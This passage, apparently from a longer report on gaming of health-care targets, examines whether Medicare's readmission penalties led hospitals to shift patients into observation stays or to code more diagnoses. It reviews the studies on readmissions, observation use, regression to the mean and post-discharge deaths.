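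Some patients who still need care will give up, pay for private treatment or die before anyone refers them again. Finding them would require someone independent of the hospital to contact a random sample of removed patients and have a doctor review their notes. The sample should include removals that hospitals reported as completed pathways, since many validated entries are recorded that way.

Duplicates and out-of-date entries build up all year, so a surge in removals each March would also suggest that hospitals were working to the target. A surge alone would not prove gaming, because a deadline can prompt a hospital to do an honest clean-up it had been putting off. But if patients removed in March came back much more often than those removed in July, the hospitals had probably lowered their standards to reach the target.

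## Readmission penalties and the move to observation stays

Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, cuts its payments to hospitals whose patients come back too often, but it counts only inpatient stays. A hospital can therefore improve its readmission rate by treating a returning patient in an ordinary ward bed and billing the stay as outpatient care, much as an English hospital can improve its waiting-time figures by taking a patient off the list. Since the penalties became law, recorded readmissions have fallen, while outpatient stays in hospital beds, known as observation stays, have become much more common.

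Critics suspect that hospitals kept returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them, to avoid the penalties. Observation stays certainly rose, and the rise makes the fall in readmissions look bigger than it was. There is much less evidence that the penalties caused the rise. Hospitals may have other reasons to change how they classify a stay, so a measure can give a false picture of progress even if nobody is gaming it.

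### How the penalty works

Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010, and the first penalties took effect in October 2012, at the start of the 2013 fiscal year. These first penalties covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Fact Sheet*, the programme added elective hip or knee replacement and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in fiscal 2015, and coronary bypass surgery in fiscal 2017. A readmission is an unplanned inpatient stay, for any reason, that begins within 30 days of discharge.

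For each condition, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates an excess readmission ratio:

Excess readmission ratio = predicted readmission rate ÷ expected readmission rate

The predicted rate reflects the hospital's own performance with its mix of patients. The expected rate is what an average hospital would have with similar patients, according to the Quality Reporting Center, a CMS contractor. A predicted-to-expected ratio of 1.10 therefore means 10% more readmissions than expected.

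CMS then compares the ratio with the median for a group of hospitals with a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under the regulation, as published by FindLaw, CMS multiplies the gap between the hospital's ratio and the median by what Medicare paid the hospital for that condition. It also applies a "neutrality modifier", which keeps Medicare's total savings the same as they would be without the groups.

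Here is the calculation for an invented hospital over two years. The median ratio is 1.00 for every condition, and the neutrality modifier is 1. The hospital performs neither of the two kinds of surgery and treats too few COPD patients for that condition to count.

| Condition | Predicted rate | Expected rate | Ratio | Excess over median | Medicare base payments | Payments for excess readmissions |
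|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 22.0% | 20.0% | 1.10 | 0.10 | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Pneumonia | 15.6% | 15.0% | 1.04 | 0.04 | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Heart attack | 13.3% | 14.0% | 0.95 | none | $3 million | $0 |

The hospital's good result for heart attacks does not offset its poor results for the other conditions. Medicare paid it $600,000 for excess readmissions. If Medicare's base payments for all the hospital's patients over the two years were $100 million, the cut is 0.6%. CMS applies that cut to the hospital's base payments for all traditional Medicare patients over the coming year, whatever their condition. If those payments would otherwise be $50 million, the hospital loses $300,000.

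A hospital could lose at most 1% of its base payments in fiscal 2013 and 2% in fiscal 2014, and the limit has been 3% since, according to FindLaw's text of the rules.

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, CMS based readmission penalties on discharges between July 2021 and June 2024. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 70.1% of hospitals faced penalties below 1%. The average penalty was 0.33% at hospitals with the largest share of Medicaid patients and 0.35% at those with the smallest.

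The fiscal 2027 rule, summarised in RISE Health's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals*, changes the readmission penalties but does not add observation stays to the count. CMS now measures performance over two years instead of three, no longer excludes patients with COVID-19, and counts readmissions among patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of people on Medicare. However, it leaves Medicare Advantage patients out when it calculates the payments for excess readmissions. The six conditions and procedures are the same as in fiscal 2026. CMS will add sepsis in fiscal 2030, after two years of confidential reports to hospitals, according to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

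### What an observation stay is

An observation stay is hospital care that Medicare classes and bills as outpatient, though the patient may stay overnight. Doctors originally used it to watch a patient for a few hours, usually in a separate unit, while deciding whether to admit them. Hospitals now also provide it on ordinary wards and even in intensive care. Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues (2021) write in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations* that observation care is often clinically indistinguishable from inpatient care. The doctor's order in the medical record makes the patient an outpatient.

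That order can be expensive for the patient. An inpatient pays a deductible that caps the cost of the hospital stay, while a patient under observation pays 20% of the charges for outpatient services. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program on the Duration of Observation Stays* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2017) also notes that time under observation does not count towards the three inpatient days Medicare requires before it will pay for a skilled nursing facility. A patient who spends three nights under observation after a fall could therefore have to pay the full cost of weeks of rehabilitation.

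The readmission measure excludes observation stays, whether they are the first stay or the return. If a patient is discharged from an inpatient stay and comes back under observation, the return does not count as a readmission. If the first stay was under observation, the patient never enters the measure, so even an inpatient return a week later does not count against the hospital.

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 heart failure patients each year, and 220 of them come back within 30 days. Five years later both numbers are the same, but the hospital uses observation stays more often.

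| | Year 1 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First stays as an inpatient | 980 | 950 |
| First stays under observation | 20 | 50 |
| Inpatient returns after an inpatient stay | 200 | 180 |
| Observation returns after an inpatient stay | 16 | 30 |
| Returns of either kind after an observation stay | 4 | 10 |
| All returns | 220 | 220 |
| Official readmission rate | 200 ÷ 980 = 20.4% | 180 ÷ 950 = 18.9% |
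| Rate counting every stay | 220 ÷ 1,000 = 22.0% | 220 ÷ 1,000 = 22.0% |

The official rate has fallen by 1.5 percentage points, although just as many patients came back. Almost all of the fall comes from placing more returning patients under observation. The 30 patients whose first stay moved to observation make little difference, because they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. If they had been healthier than average, as observation patients often are, moving them would have raised the official rate.

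### Readmissions and observation stays, 2007 to 2015

The best-known study of the question, *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues, 2016), is by researchers at the federal health department, which runs the programme. They used Medicare claims for nearly 53 million first stays at 3,387 hospitals between October 2007 and May 2015. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that readmissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia fell 3.7 percentage points, from 21.5% to 17.8%. The share of these patients who came back under observation rose 2.1 points, from 2.6% to 4.7%.

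The timing does not fit well with a swap of readmissions for observation stays, although those totals look like one. The study divided the years into periods before the law, between the law and the first penalties, and after the penalties began. The table gives the monthly change in each period, in percentage points. "Targeted" means the three conditions that the penalties covered at first.

| | Readmissions, targeted | Readmissions, other conditions | Observation returns, targeted | Observation returns, other conditions |
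|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 to March 2010 | −0.017 | −0.008 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| April 2010 to September 2012 | −0.103 | −0.061 | +0.025 | +0.021 |
| October 2012 to May 2015 | −0.005 | −0.004 | +0.033 | +0.023 |

After the law passed, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell about six times faster than before, dropping by roughly 3.1 percentage points over the next 30 months. Returns for observation stays rose by about 0.75 points over the same period, but would have risen by 0.6 points at their old pace. The extra 0.15 points is far too small to account for the drop in readmissions.

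After October 2012, recorded readmissions barely fell, while observation returns for the targeted conditions rose by about another percentage point. Zuckerman and colleagues found that the combined rate of inpatient and observation returns had started to rise slightly.

They also looked for substitution within individual hospitals. If hospitals were relabelling readmissions as observation stays, those with the largest rise in observation stays should have had the largest fall in readmissions. Across 2,936 hospitals, the correlation between the two changes was −0.03, which was not statistically significant.

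This test is weak because it appears to compare each hospital's rates at only two points, April 2010 and the start of October 2012. The average hospital discharged only about 25 patients a month with the targeted conditions, and about 3% of such patients came back under observation, or less than one a month. With numbers that small, chance would hide most of a real link. The national trends are better evidence than the correlation against a large shift from readmissions to observation stays.

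### The objection from Woolhandler and Himmelstein

Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that observation stays were rising instead because hospitals were confused about which inpatient stays Medicare's contract auditors would reject. Medicare had hired the auditors to look for inpatient stays that should have been outpatient ones.

Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein (2016) questioned this in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, a letter to the journal that had published the study. Observation use had risen continuously for years, and they thought it unlikely that hospitals had grown more and more confused throughout and had given up billions of dollars as a result by billing for observation.

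Confusion about the rules may explain some of the move to observation stays, and it ought to fade as hospitals learn them. But a hospital that understood the rules could also have moved towards observation as audits spread, because an auditor who rejects an inpatient bill can take back the payment. A cautious hospital might prefer the smaller observation payment to that risk.

The letter also doesn't explain why returns under observation rose for conditions that carried no penalty. In 2007, patients with targeted and other conditions were about equally likely to return under observation, at 2.6% and 2.5%, and by 2015 the rates had risen to 4.7% and 4.2%. Most of the rise was therefore common to both groups, and only about 0.4 of the 2.1 percentage points was specific to the targeted conditions. The penalties might explain some of that 0.4. They could explain the rest only if they had also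 changed how hospitals treated patients whose returns carried no penalty, and had started to do so before the law existed.

### Patients who return around day 30

The 30-day limit allows a sharper test of whether hospitals use observation stays to avoid penalties. Patients who return on day 30 are probably about as ill as those who return on day 31, but only the day-30 returns can count against the hospital. If hospitals are avoiding penalties this way, they should use observation more for patients who return just before the limit than for those who return just after it. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, avoids comparing different years or different diseases.

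Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2018), in *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, compared observation use among heart failure patients who returned just before and just after the 30-day limit, and found no difference overall. But at hospitals that had not been penalized, observation use was 5.4% higher just before the limit. This is a relative difference, so a hospital that placed 20% of patients returning just after the limit under observation would have done the same for about 21% of those returning just before it.

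The effect appeared only at hospitals without a penalty, even though the others had more to gain. One possible reason is that relabelling works, so hospitals that do it are less likely to be penalised. In their 2017 study, the researchers suggested a milder version of this idea, expecting hospitals without penalties to have a more thorough strategy for keeping readmissions down.

In that earlier study, Albritton and colleagues used the same method to examine the length of 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals. A hospital trying to avoid a readmission might keep a patient under observation for longer instead of admitting them. At hospitals without penalties, stays were about an hour longer just before day 30, but this result was not statistically significant in other reasonable versions of the model. They found no effect at penalised hospitals or overall.

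A difference found in one subgroup but not in the whole sample could be due to chance, but it is somewhat more believable because it appears in both the use and the length of observation stays. At most, it suggests a small amount of gaming at some hospitals.

The day-30 test could also miss gaming, because it can only detect hospitals that behave differently on either side of the limit. A doctor in a busy emergency department may not know whether a patient went home 29 or 32 days ago. If managers told staff to use observation for anyone who had been in hospital recently, patients on both sides of the limit would get the same treatment and the test would not detect the gaming.

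### How much observation flatters the readmission rate

The official readmission rate leaves out patients under observation whether or not hospitals relabelled them on purpose. Sheehy and colleagues (2021) counted every inpatient and observation stay in traditional Medicare from January to November 2014. For heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and COPD, 18% of returns to hospital did not count as readmissions because the first stay, the return or both were under observation. In 53% of these cases only the return was under observation, in 34% only the first stay was, and in 13% both were.

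The 18% may not apply exactly to the patients the penalties cover. Sheehy and colleagues included 3.8 million first stays over 11 months, while Zuckerman and colleagues, who used the programme's own criteria, included about 930,000 in a year for three of the same four conditions. Sheehy and colleagues' broader group may include more patients whom hospitals tend to keep under observation.

A single year's data also can't show the trend. If 18% of returns had always gone uncounted, the official rate would be too low every year but would still fall by about the right proportion. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, therefore recalculated the change over time. They used a 20% sample of Medicare claims, with 8.9 million first stays, and compared the 15 months before the law with October 2012 to the end of 2015. They also limited the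 number of diagnoses used per patient so that a change in coding rules would not distort the result.

| Change in 30-day returns, in percentage points | Targeted conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stays only, as in the official measure | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Observation counted as a return | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Observation counted as a return and as a first stay | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

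The fall for targeted conditions shrinks from 1.48 points to 0.66. Both figures are smaller than the 3.7 points in the 2016 study, partly because they are differences between averages over long periods rather than between the first year and the last.

The final column estimates the effect of the programme itself. If the penalties worked, returns should have fallen more for the penalised conditions than for others. On the official measure, they fell 0.35 points more. When observation stays are counted in both places, they fell 0.10 points less, a difference that is not statistically significant.

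The middle row partly explains why. For the targeted conditions, counting observation returns accounts for nearly all of the correction, and adding first stays changes the result by only 0.06 points. For the other conditions, adding first stays increases the fall from 0.42 to 0.76 points. Observation grew from 14% to 21% of first stays for those conditions, and observation patients were much less likely to return than inpatients. As hospitals moved these patients out of the official measure, the remaining inpatients were probably more likely to return, which hid part of the improvement. The official measure therefore exaggerated the improvement for the targeted conditions and understated it for the comparison group.

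Sabbatini and colleagues got almost the same answer when they repeated the analysis using only conditions with less than 10% of stays under observation. Conditions that hospitals often handle under observation, such as chest pain and fainting, are so unlike heart failure that including them could have made the original comparison unfair.

The correction may still go too far. Medicare's claims do not show whether a patient under observation spent two nights on a ward or several hours in an emergency department bed. Some of the extra observation returns may be patients whom doctors would once have examined and sent home, and counting them as readmissions would understate the improvement. The true fall is probably between 0.66 and 1.48 points, and closer to 0.66 if most observation stays resemble inpatient care as much as Sheehy and colleagues think.

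### Whether the penalties caused the rise

Several of the same researchers then asked whether the programme had led hospitals to use more observation. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023) examined 7.2 million stays. Earlier studies had looked for observation only when patients returned to hospital, but this one covered all stays, so it would also include observation used for the first stay.

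Between the 15 months before the law and the two years after the penalties began, observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of stays for the targeted conditions. For comparable conditions without penalties, it rose from 4.2% to 5.8%. After the penalties began, observation grew 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the targeted conditions, which Wright and colleagues judged too small to matter. They also found no sign that penalized hospitals had behaved differently from others.

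That conclusion depends on how one expects other causes, such as audits and changes in medicine, to affect observation use. Observation use rose by 1.8 percentage points for the targeted conditions and 1.7 for the others, but this was an 84% increase for the targeted conditions and only a 40% increase for the others. If the other causes added the same number of percentage points to both groups, they explain almost the whole rise for the targeted conditions. If they multiplied observation use by the same factor in both groups, the rate for the targeted conditions should have reached only about 3.0%, which leaves about half the rise unexplained.

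In the 2016 figures on returns, the two groups started from almost the same level, so it hardly matters whether the rise is measured in points or percentages. About four-fifths of the rise was common to both groups. The penalties quite possibly contributed to the rise, but they were probably a minor cause.

The evidence on COPD is less clear. After CMS added it to the programme, observation rose from 8.4% to 11.9% of COPD stays, compared with a rise from 5.3% to 6.6% for other conditions. The difference in monthly growth was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

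Wright and colleagues also argue that relabelling would have cost hospitals more than it saved. A hospital can lose more than 75% of the payment for a stay by billing it as observation, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64% of Medicare patient revenue. This is a good argument against moving patients to observation in large numbers, but it is less convincing for a few carefully chosen returning patients.

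The invented hospital in the penalty example had about 110 heart failure readmissions over two years, when an average hospital would have had 100. If it had kept ten of those patients under observation instead, it would have lost $6,000 on each, or $60,000 in total. Its ratio for heart failure would have fallen to 1.00, and its penalty the next year would have been $200,000 smaller. The real saving would be lower, because the model CMS uses pulls each hospital's predicted rate towards the average. But a hospital that knew in time that it was heading for a penalty could have made money this way, so the finances alone do not rule out gaming.

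### Audits and the two-midnight rule

Payment audits are a more likely cause of most of the rise. Medicare extended its recovery audits to the whole country in 2009. The auditors often targeted short inpatient stays that they thought hospitals should have billed as observation. They identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in fiscal 2013, about seven times the $521 million in readmission penalties for fiscal 2022. The years differ, and some of the $3.65 billion may not have come from short stays, but hospitals had more money at stake in the audits. The audits also weren't limited to the conditions in the readmissions programme, which fits the similar rise among patients with and without those conditions.

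A hospital that reclassifies patients as under observation to satisfy an auditor is not gaming the readmission measure, and it may be following Medicare's rules more closely than before. But the change affects its official readmission rate in the same way as if the hospital had made it to avoid a penalty.

The two-midnight rule also encouraged observation stays. Since October 2013, Medicare has generally treated a stay as inpatient only if the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care that crosses at least two midnights. The rule probably contributed less to the rise than its fame suggests, since observation had already been growing for at least six years, and Wright and colleagues found no significant change in the trend around the date the rule took effect. Hospitals also do not always follow the rule closely. Sheehy and colleagues note that observation stays commonly last more than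 two midnights.

Audits cannot be the whole explanation, because observation stays were already rising before 2009, although Medicare had first piloted the audits on a smaller scale. Hospitals have also become better at treating people without admitting them. Between 2006 and 2016, outpatient services under Medicare grew by 49% while inpatient discharges fell by 22%, according to figures from Congress's Medicare advisers in Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023), *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*. The same advisers looked for a shift to observation stays to avoid penalties between 2010 and 2016 and did not find one.

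Sheehy and her co-authors conclude that the measure is at fault, since most hospitals were using observation as Medicare's rules required. They acknowledge that national data could hide gaming at individual hospitals, and the results of the day-30 study hint at such gaming.

Medicare is still moving care out of the inpatient category. CMS is phasing out its list of procedures that it pays for only when the patient is an inpatient, beginning with 285 mostly musculoskeletal procedures in 2026 (CMS, 2025). When a hospital bills one of these operations as outpatient care, there is no inpatient discharge, so a return within 30 days cannot count as a readmission after that operation.

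## Severity coding, deaths and the real effect of the readmission penalties

A hospital can lower its official readmission rate without preventing any readmissions by recording more diagnoses for its patients. Medicare adjusts each hospital's rate for how ill its patients were, which it judges from the diagnosis codes on their bills. The number of recorded diagnoses rose sharply around the time the penalties became law, and this rise accounts for roughly half of the apparent improvement in readmissions. Most of the rise seems to have come from a new billing form with room for more diagnoses, not from gaming.

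### How extra diagnoses lower an adjusted rate

Adjusted readmission rates work much like the mortality ratios at Stafford. Researchers divide the actual number of readmissions by the number expected from patients' recorded illnesses, then multiply the result by the average readmission rate.

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 heart failure patients a year, and 220 of them return within 30 days. The statistical model gives patients with recorded kidney failure a 28% risk of returning and everyone else an 18% risk. In the second year the hospital treats the same mix of patients, but its doctors record kidney failure for 200 patients for whom they would previously have left it out.

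| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney failure recorded | 200 | 400 |
| Expected returns among them (28%) | 56 | 112 |
| Expected returns among the rest (18%) | 144 | 108 |
| Total expected returns | 200 | 220 |
| Actual returns | 220 | 220 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Adjusted rate, if the average is 20% | 22% | 20% |

The hospital now looks average, and would probably owe no penalty for heart failure.

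A hospital that records kidney failure more often gains only if other hospitals don't do the same. Medicare compares each hospital with an average one, so if every hospital recorded more kidney failure, the extra risk attached to it would shrink. But a researcher who applied the same risk estimates to the whole period would find a national fall in risk-adjusted readmissions even if patients were readmitted just as often.

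Medicare also counts diagnoses from the stay and the 12 months before it, but ignores those that appear only during the stay and could be complications of care, according to *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims to Inform Hospital Quality Measure Risk Adjustment Models*. Otherwise a hospital could earn credit for an infection it had caused. To game the adjustment, a hospital would therefore have to record more diagnoses at earlier visits, often before it knew that the patient would return with heart failure.

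### The longer claims form of 2011

Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) examined 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014. They attributed 63% of the fall in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. Secondary diagnoses, those recorded besides the main reason for the stay, rose by 39% at the 3,259 hospitals that faced penalties and by 20% at the 1,115 that did not.

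That difference looks like gaming. Andrew Ryan, one of the researchers, pointed out that hospitals might instead have recorded too little illness before the programme, although health care providers have a long history of coding more illness when it pays.

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, found a more mundane explanation in a change to the electronic form for Medicare claims. Until the end of 2010, the form had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth code for the external cause of an injury. In January 2011, after the law passed but before the first penalties, most hospitals moved to a version with room for 25. The share of admissions with nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% had eleven or more.

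The share of patients with eight or fewer diagnosis codes barely changed. If hospitals had been trying to record more illness, they would presumably have added codes for those patients too. The old form's limit also helps explain why coding rose more at hospitals that faced penalties. Their patients had more diagnoses to begin with, so the limit had cut off more of those diagnoses.

To remove the effect of the new form, Ody and colleagues calculated each patient's risk twice, once from every code on the previous year's claims and once from only the first nine on each claim. The two adjusted readmission rates were almost identical until December 2010 and then separated. Between the passage of the law and the first penalties, the rate fell by 1.22 percentage points a year using all the codes and by 0.71 using the first nine. Subtracting the slow decline already under way leaves falls of 1.04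 and 0.54 points a year, so the correction removes 48% of the improvement. The remaining 0.54 points a year comes to 1.35 points over the 30 months.

This correction works only if hospitals list the most important diagnoses first, which Ody and colleagues found they did. Tsugawa and colleagues tested the same point by tracking how common five illnesses appeared to be before and after the change. Ody and Cutler (2019), in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, describe the results. With all 24 secondary codes, patients seemed to become sicker, and with eight chosen at random they seemed to become healthier. The first eight codes gave the most consistent picture. (Ody and Cutler also worked on the nine-code study, so their commentary is not an outside verdict on it.)

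*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), which covers 48 million discharges, provides further support. On 1 January 2011 the number of conditions recorded per patient jumped by 17.7% for the diagnoses the penalties covered and by 17.9% for the others. If hospitals had been coding to avoid penalties, the increase should have been concentrated in the covered diagnoses.

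The extra codes also contained real information about readmission risk. Sukul and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher risk to a patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. Adding recorded conditions to the model raised that rate by 3.8 percentage points before the change and 4.7 after it.

One of their results does fit selective coding. After hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, they recorded about 0.2 more conditions per patient for the penalised diagnoses and slightly fewer for other diagnoses. The increase was less than half as large as the 2011 jump.

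The 2011 change was not gaming, even though the measure improved and care did not. Hospitals only had to fill in a longer form accurately for the measure to improve, and a fuller record of a patient's illnesses is useful in itself. The mistake was comparing adjusted rates from before and after the change without accounting for the longer form.

### Whether the penalties caused the remaining fall

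Readmissions fell more for the conditions the penalties covered, which is partly why early studies credited the penalties with the decline. But those conditions started with higher readmission rates. If every rate falls by a tenth, a rate of 20% drops by 2 percentage points and a rate of 15% drops by 1.5.

Ody and colleagues found that this accounted for most of the difference. Over the 30 months, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 0.54 percentage points more than for other conditions. When the falls were measured as a proportion of the starting rates, the extra fall was equivalent to only about 0.25 points and was not statistically significant. The targeted conditions also did no better at penalised hospitals than at exempt hospitals, which were small and mostly rural. Ody and colleagues concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the system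 by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

Early studies also found that penalised hospitals improved more than others. Some of that improvement was bound to happen by chance, an effect called regression to the mean. A hospital whose patients always have a 20% risk of readmission will average 40 readmissions per 200 patients, but it could easily have 46 (23%) one year and 36 (18%) the next. If Medicare penalises it for the bad year, the better year that follows will look like a response to the penalty.

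*Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,258 hospitals and is summarised in Mathias (2019), *Effect of 'regression to the mean' on excess readmissions*. Hospitals with more readmissions than expected when Medicare set the first penalties improved over the next three years, while the others got worse. The researchers also simulated the programme on data from three years earlier, and hospitals with high rates appeared to respond to penalties that did not exist. They estimated that chance explained between 74% and 86% of the extra improvement at penalised hospitals, which leaves about 0.35 percentage points.

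Regression to the mean exaggerates the gap between penalised hospitals and others. It does not explain the national fall in readmissions, because lucky and unlucky years largely cancel out across thousands of hospitals.

A drop in admissions of all kinds might explain that fall. Medical Xpress' *Study offers alternative explanation for much-heralded decline in hospital readmission rates* (2019) describes a simulation by Michael McWilliams and colleagues at Harvard. Admissions per person fell by 13% between 2009 and 2014, while the readmission rate fell from 17.5% to 15.5%. The researchers deleted random admissions from the 2009 data until the total matched each later year's, and the recalculated readmission rate fell by as much as the real one had.

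Most readmissions have little to do with the quality of the first stay, so when people go into hospital less often, two of their stays are less likely to fall within 30 days of each other. Reducing a readmission rate of 17.5% by 13% gives 15.2%, which is close to the observed rate.

The simulation removed admissions at random, but the admissions that disappeared were probably those of healthier patients, whom doctors had begun to treat without a hospital stay. The patients who were still admitted would then have been more likely to return, so the readmission rate should have fallen by less than in the simulation unless something else was improving. McWilliams and colleagues have shown only that fewer admissions could explain the fall.

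*Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals with many Medicare patients cut readmissions no more than other hospitals did, even though penalties on Medicare payments should matter most to them.

### The dispute over deaths

If hospitals avoided penalties by turning away people who needed to be admitted, some of those people would have died. Researchers agree that deaths soon after discharge became more common among heart failure patients, but they disagree about whether the programme was responsible.

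Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, studied 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 hospitals in a voluntary heart failure registry. The adjusted 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% before the law (January 2006 to March 2010) to 18.4% in the penalty period (October 2012 to December 2014). Over the same periods, the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and the one-year death rate rose from 31.3% to 36.3%.

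These alarming numbers come from comparing two averages, so they include any rise that was already under way. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, allowed for this by comparing four 30-month periods between April 2005 and March 2015, two before the law and two after it. The study covered 7.9 million hospital stays that the patient survived. The table shows the change, in percentage points, from each period to the next in the share of patients who died within 30 days of discharge.

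| | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two periods before the law | +0.27 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| After the law passed | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.08 |
| After the penalties began | +0.52 | +0.44 | no significant change |

For heart failure, the death rate therefore rose 0.22 percentage points more than the earlier trend after the law passed, and 0.25 points more after the penalties began. An extra 0.25 points would be about 800 deaths a year among the roughly 320,000 annual heart failure stays in the study. For heart attacks, the death rate after the law passed was below its earlier trend.

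In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) examined much the same population, with 4 million hospital stays for heart failure, 3.5 million for pneumonia and 1.7 million for heart attack between 2006 and 2014. They fitted a trend line to the monthly death rates and tested whether its slope changed when the law passed or when the penalties began. For deaths after discharge, the slope did not change significantly at either date for any of the three conditions. Among heart failure patients, these deaths had been rising since 2007, three years before the law.

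The two national studies differ less in their heart failure estimates than in their conclusions. Khera and colleagues found that the death rate after discharge rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the law and 0.010 points a month after it. By a rough calculation, the faster rise would put the rate an average of about 0.09 points above the earlier trend over the next 30 months, with a margin of error from 0.03 below to 0.23 above. The other study's estimate of 0.22 points is just inside that range.

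The two studies do disagree about pneumonia, mainly because they found different earlier trends in deaths. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths were almost flat before the law, so the later rise stood out. Khera and colleagues began their study period nine months later, adjusted for illness differently, and found that deaths were already rising before the law.

The measured death rate also depends on when counting starts. Counts of deaths after discharge exclude patients who die on the ward but include those who leave for a hospice and die there a week later. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths in hospital among heart failure patients fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. Some of that rise may be deaths that would previously have happened in hospital. When Wadhera and colleagues instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found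 no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions.

Moving deaths from the ward to the home or hospice can't be the whole explanation, because the combined death rate for heart failure also rose, from 12.7% to 13.6%. But the mix of patients had changed too, as heart failure admissions per person fell by 9.1% between 2010 and 2017, according to the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. If all the patients who were no longer admitted would have survived, their absence alone could raise the death rate from 12.7% to 14.0% without any additional deaths. This is an upper limit, since some of those patients would have died anyway.

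Wadhera and colleagues found that the extra deaths were mainly among patients who had not been readmitted. This pattern would appear if hospitals had refused beds to people who needed them, but also if more patients were choosing hospice care, because hospice patients rarely go back to hospital.

Fonarow and colleagues (2017) made a stronger case for harm by projecting that, without the programme, heart failure deaths after discharge would have fallen from 7.9% to 6.6%. Even a flat death rate would look like serious harm compared with that projection. The projection is hard to accept if deaths had been rising since 2007.

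*Association of Changing Hospital Readmission Rates With Mortality Rates After Hospital Discharge* (Dharmarajan, Wang and colleagues, 2017) instead compared hospitals with one another, using more than 5 million stays from 2008 to 2014. Hospitals where readmissions fell more also tended to have slightly lower death rates after discharge. This is evidence against the idea that cutting readmissions kills patients, but the link was weak, and well-run hospitals may improve at both. The method would also miss any harm that occurred equally at every hospital. Six of the researchers also worked on the Khera study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

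MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) found "no compelling evidence" that the programme had increased deaths. In its analysis, unadjusted death rates from 2010 to 2016 rose for heart failure but fell for heart attack and pneumonia. After adjustment, all three fell. In 2008, MedPAC had recommended penalties for high readmission rates, so it was assessing a policy it had helped to create.

The longer claims form makes its adjusted figures harder to interpret. Fuller coding lowers adjusted death rates as well as adjusted readmission rates, so it could hide a real increase in deaths. MedPAC later accepted that coding explained part of the fall. This is less of a problem for Khera and colleagues, who found similar trends without adjustment.

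The 1.4-point rise in the registry study probably came mostly from an older trend that continued and a change in which patients hospitals admitted. A much smaller increase in heart failure deaths remains possible. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, a 2023 paper on heart failure in Western Australia, still described the question of harm as under "ongoing debate".

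### What remains of the improvement

Another Gupta, an economist, tried to isolate the effect of the penalties in a 2017 working paper that Ody and Cutler consider the most robust. Medicare's original adjustment ignored poverty, although poorer patients are more likely to return to hospital. Hospitals with many poor patients therefore faced a higher risk of penalties for reasons largely outside their control. Gupta found that these hospitals reduced readmissions more than others did, and estimated that the programme had lowered the readmission rate by about one percentage point. He also found that it had reduced deaths.

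His method assumes that hospitals with poorer patients would otherwise have followed the same trend as other hospitals, but they might not have, since they had more room to improve.

The main estimates measure different things, so it would be wrong to subtract one from another.

| Study | Percentage points | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman and colleagues | 3.7 | Whole fall for the targeted conditions, 2007 to 2015 |
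| Ody and colleagues | 1.35 | Fall beyond the earlier trend, corrected for the longer claims form |
| Sabbatini and colleagues | 0.66 | Fall between period averages, corrected for the form and for observation stays |
| Gupta, the economist | about 1 | Effect of a higher risk of penalties |
| Joshi and colleagues | 0.35 | Extra fall at penalised hospitals, corrected for regression to the mean |

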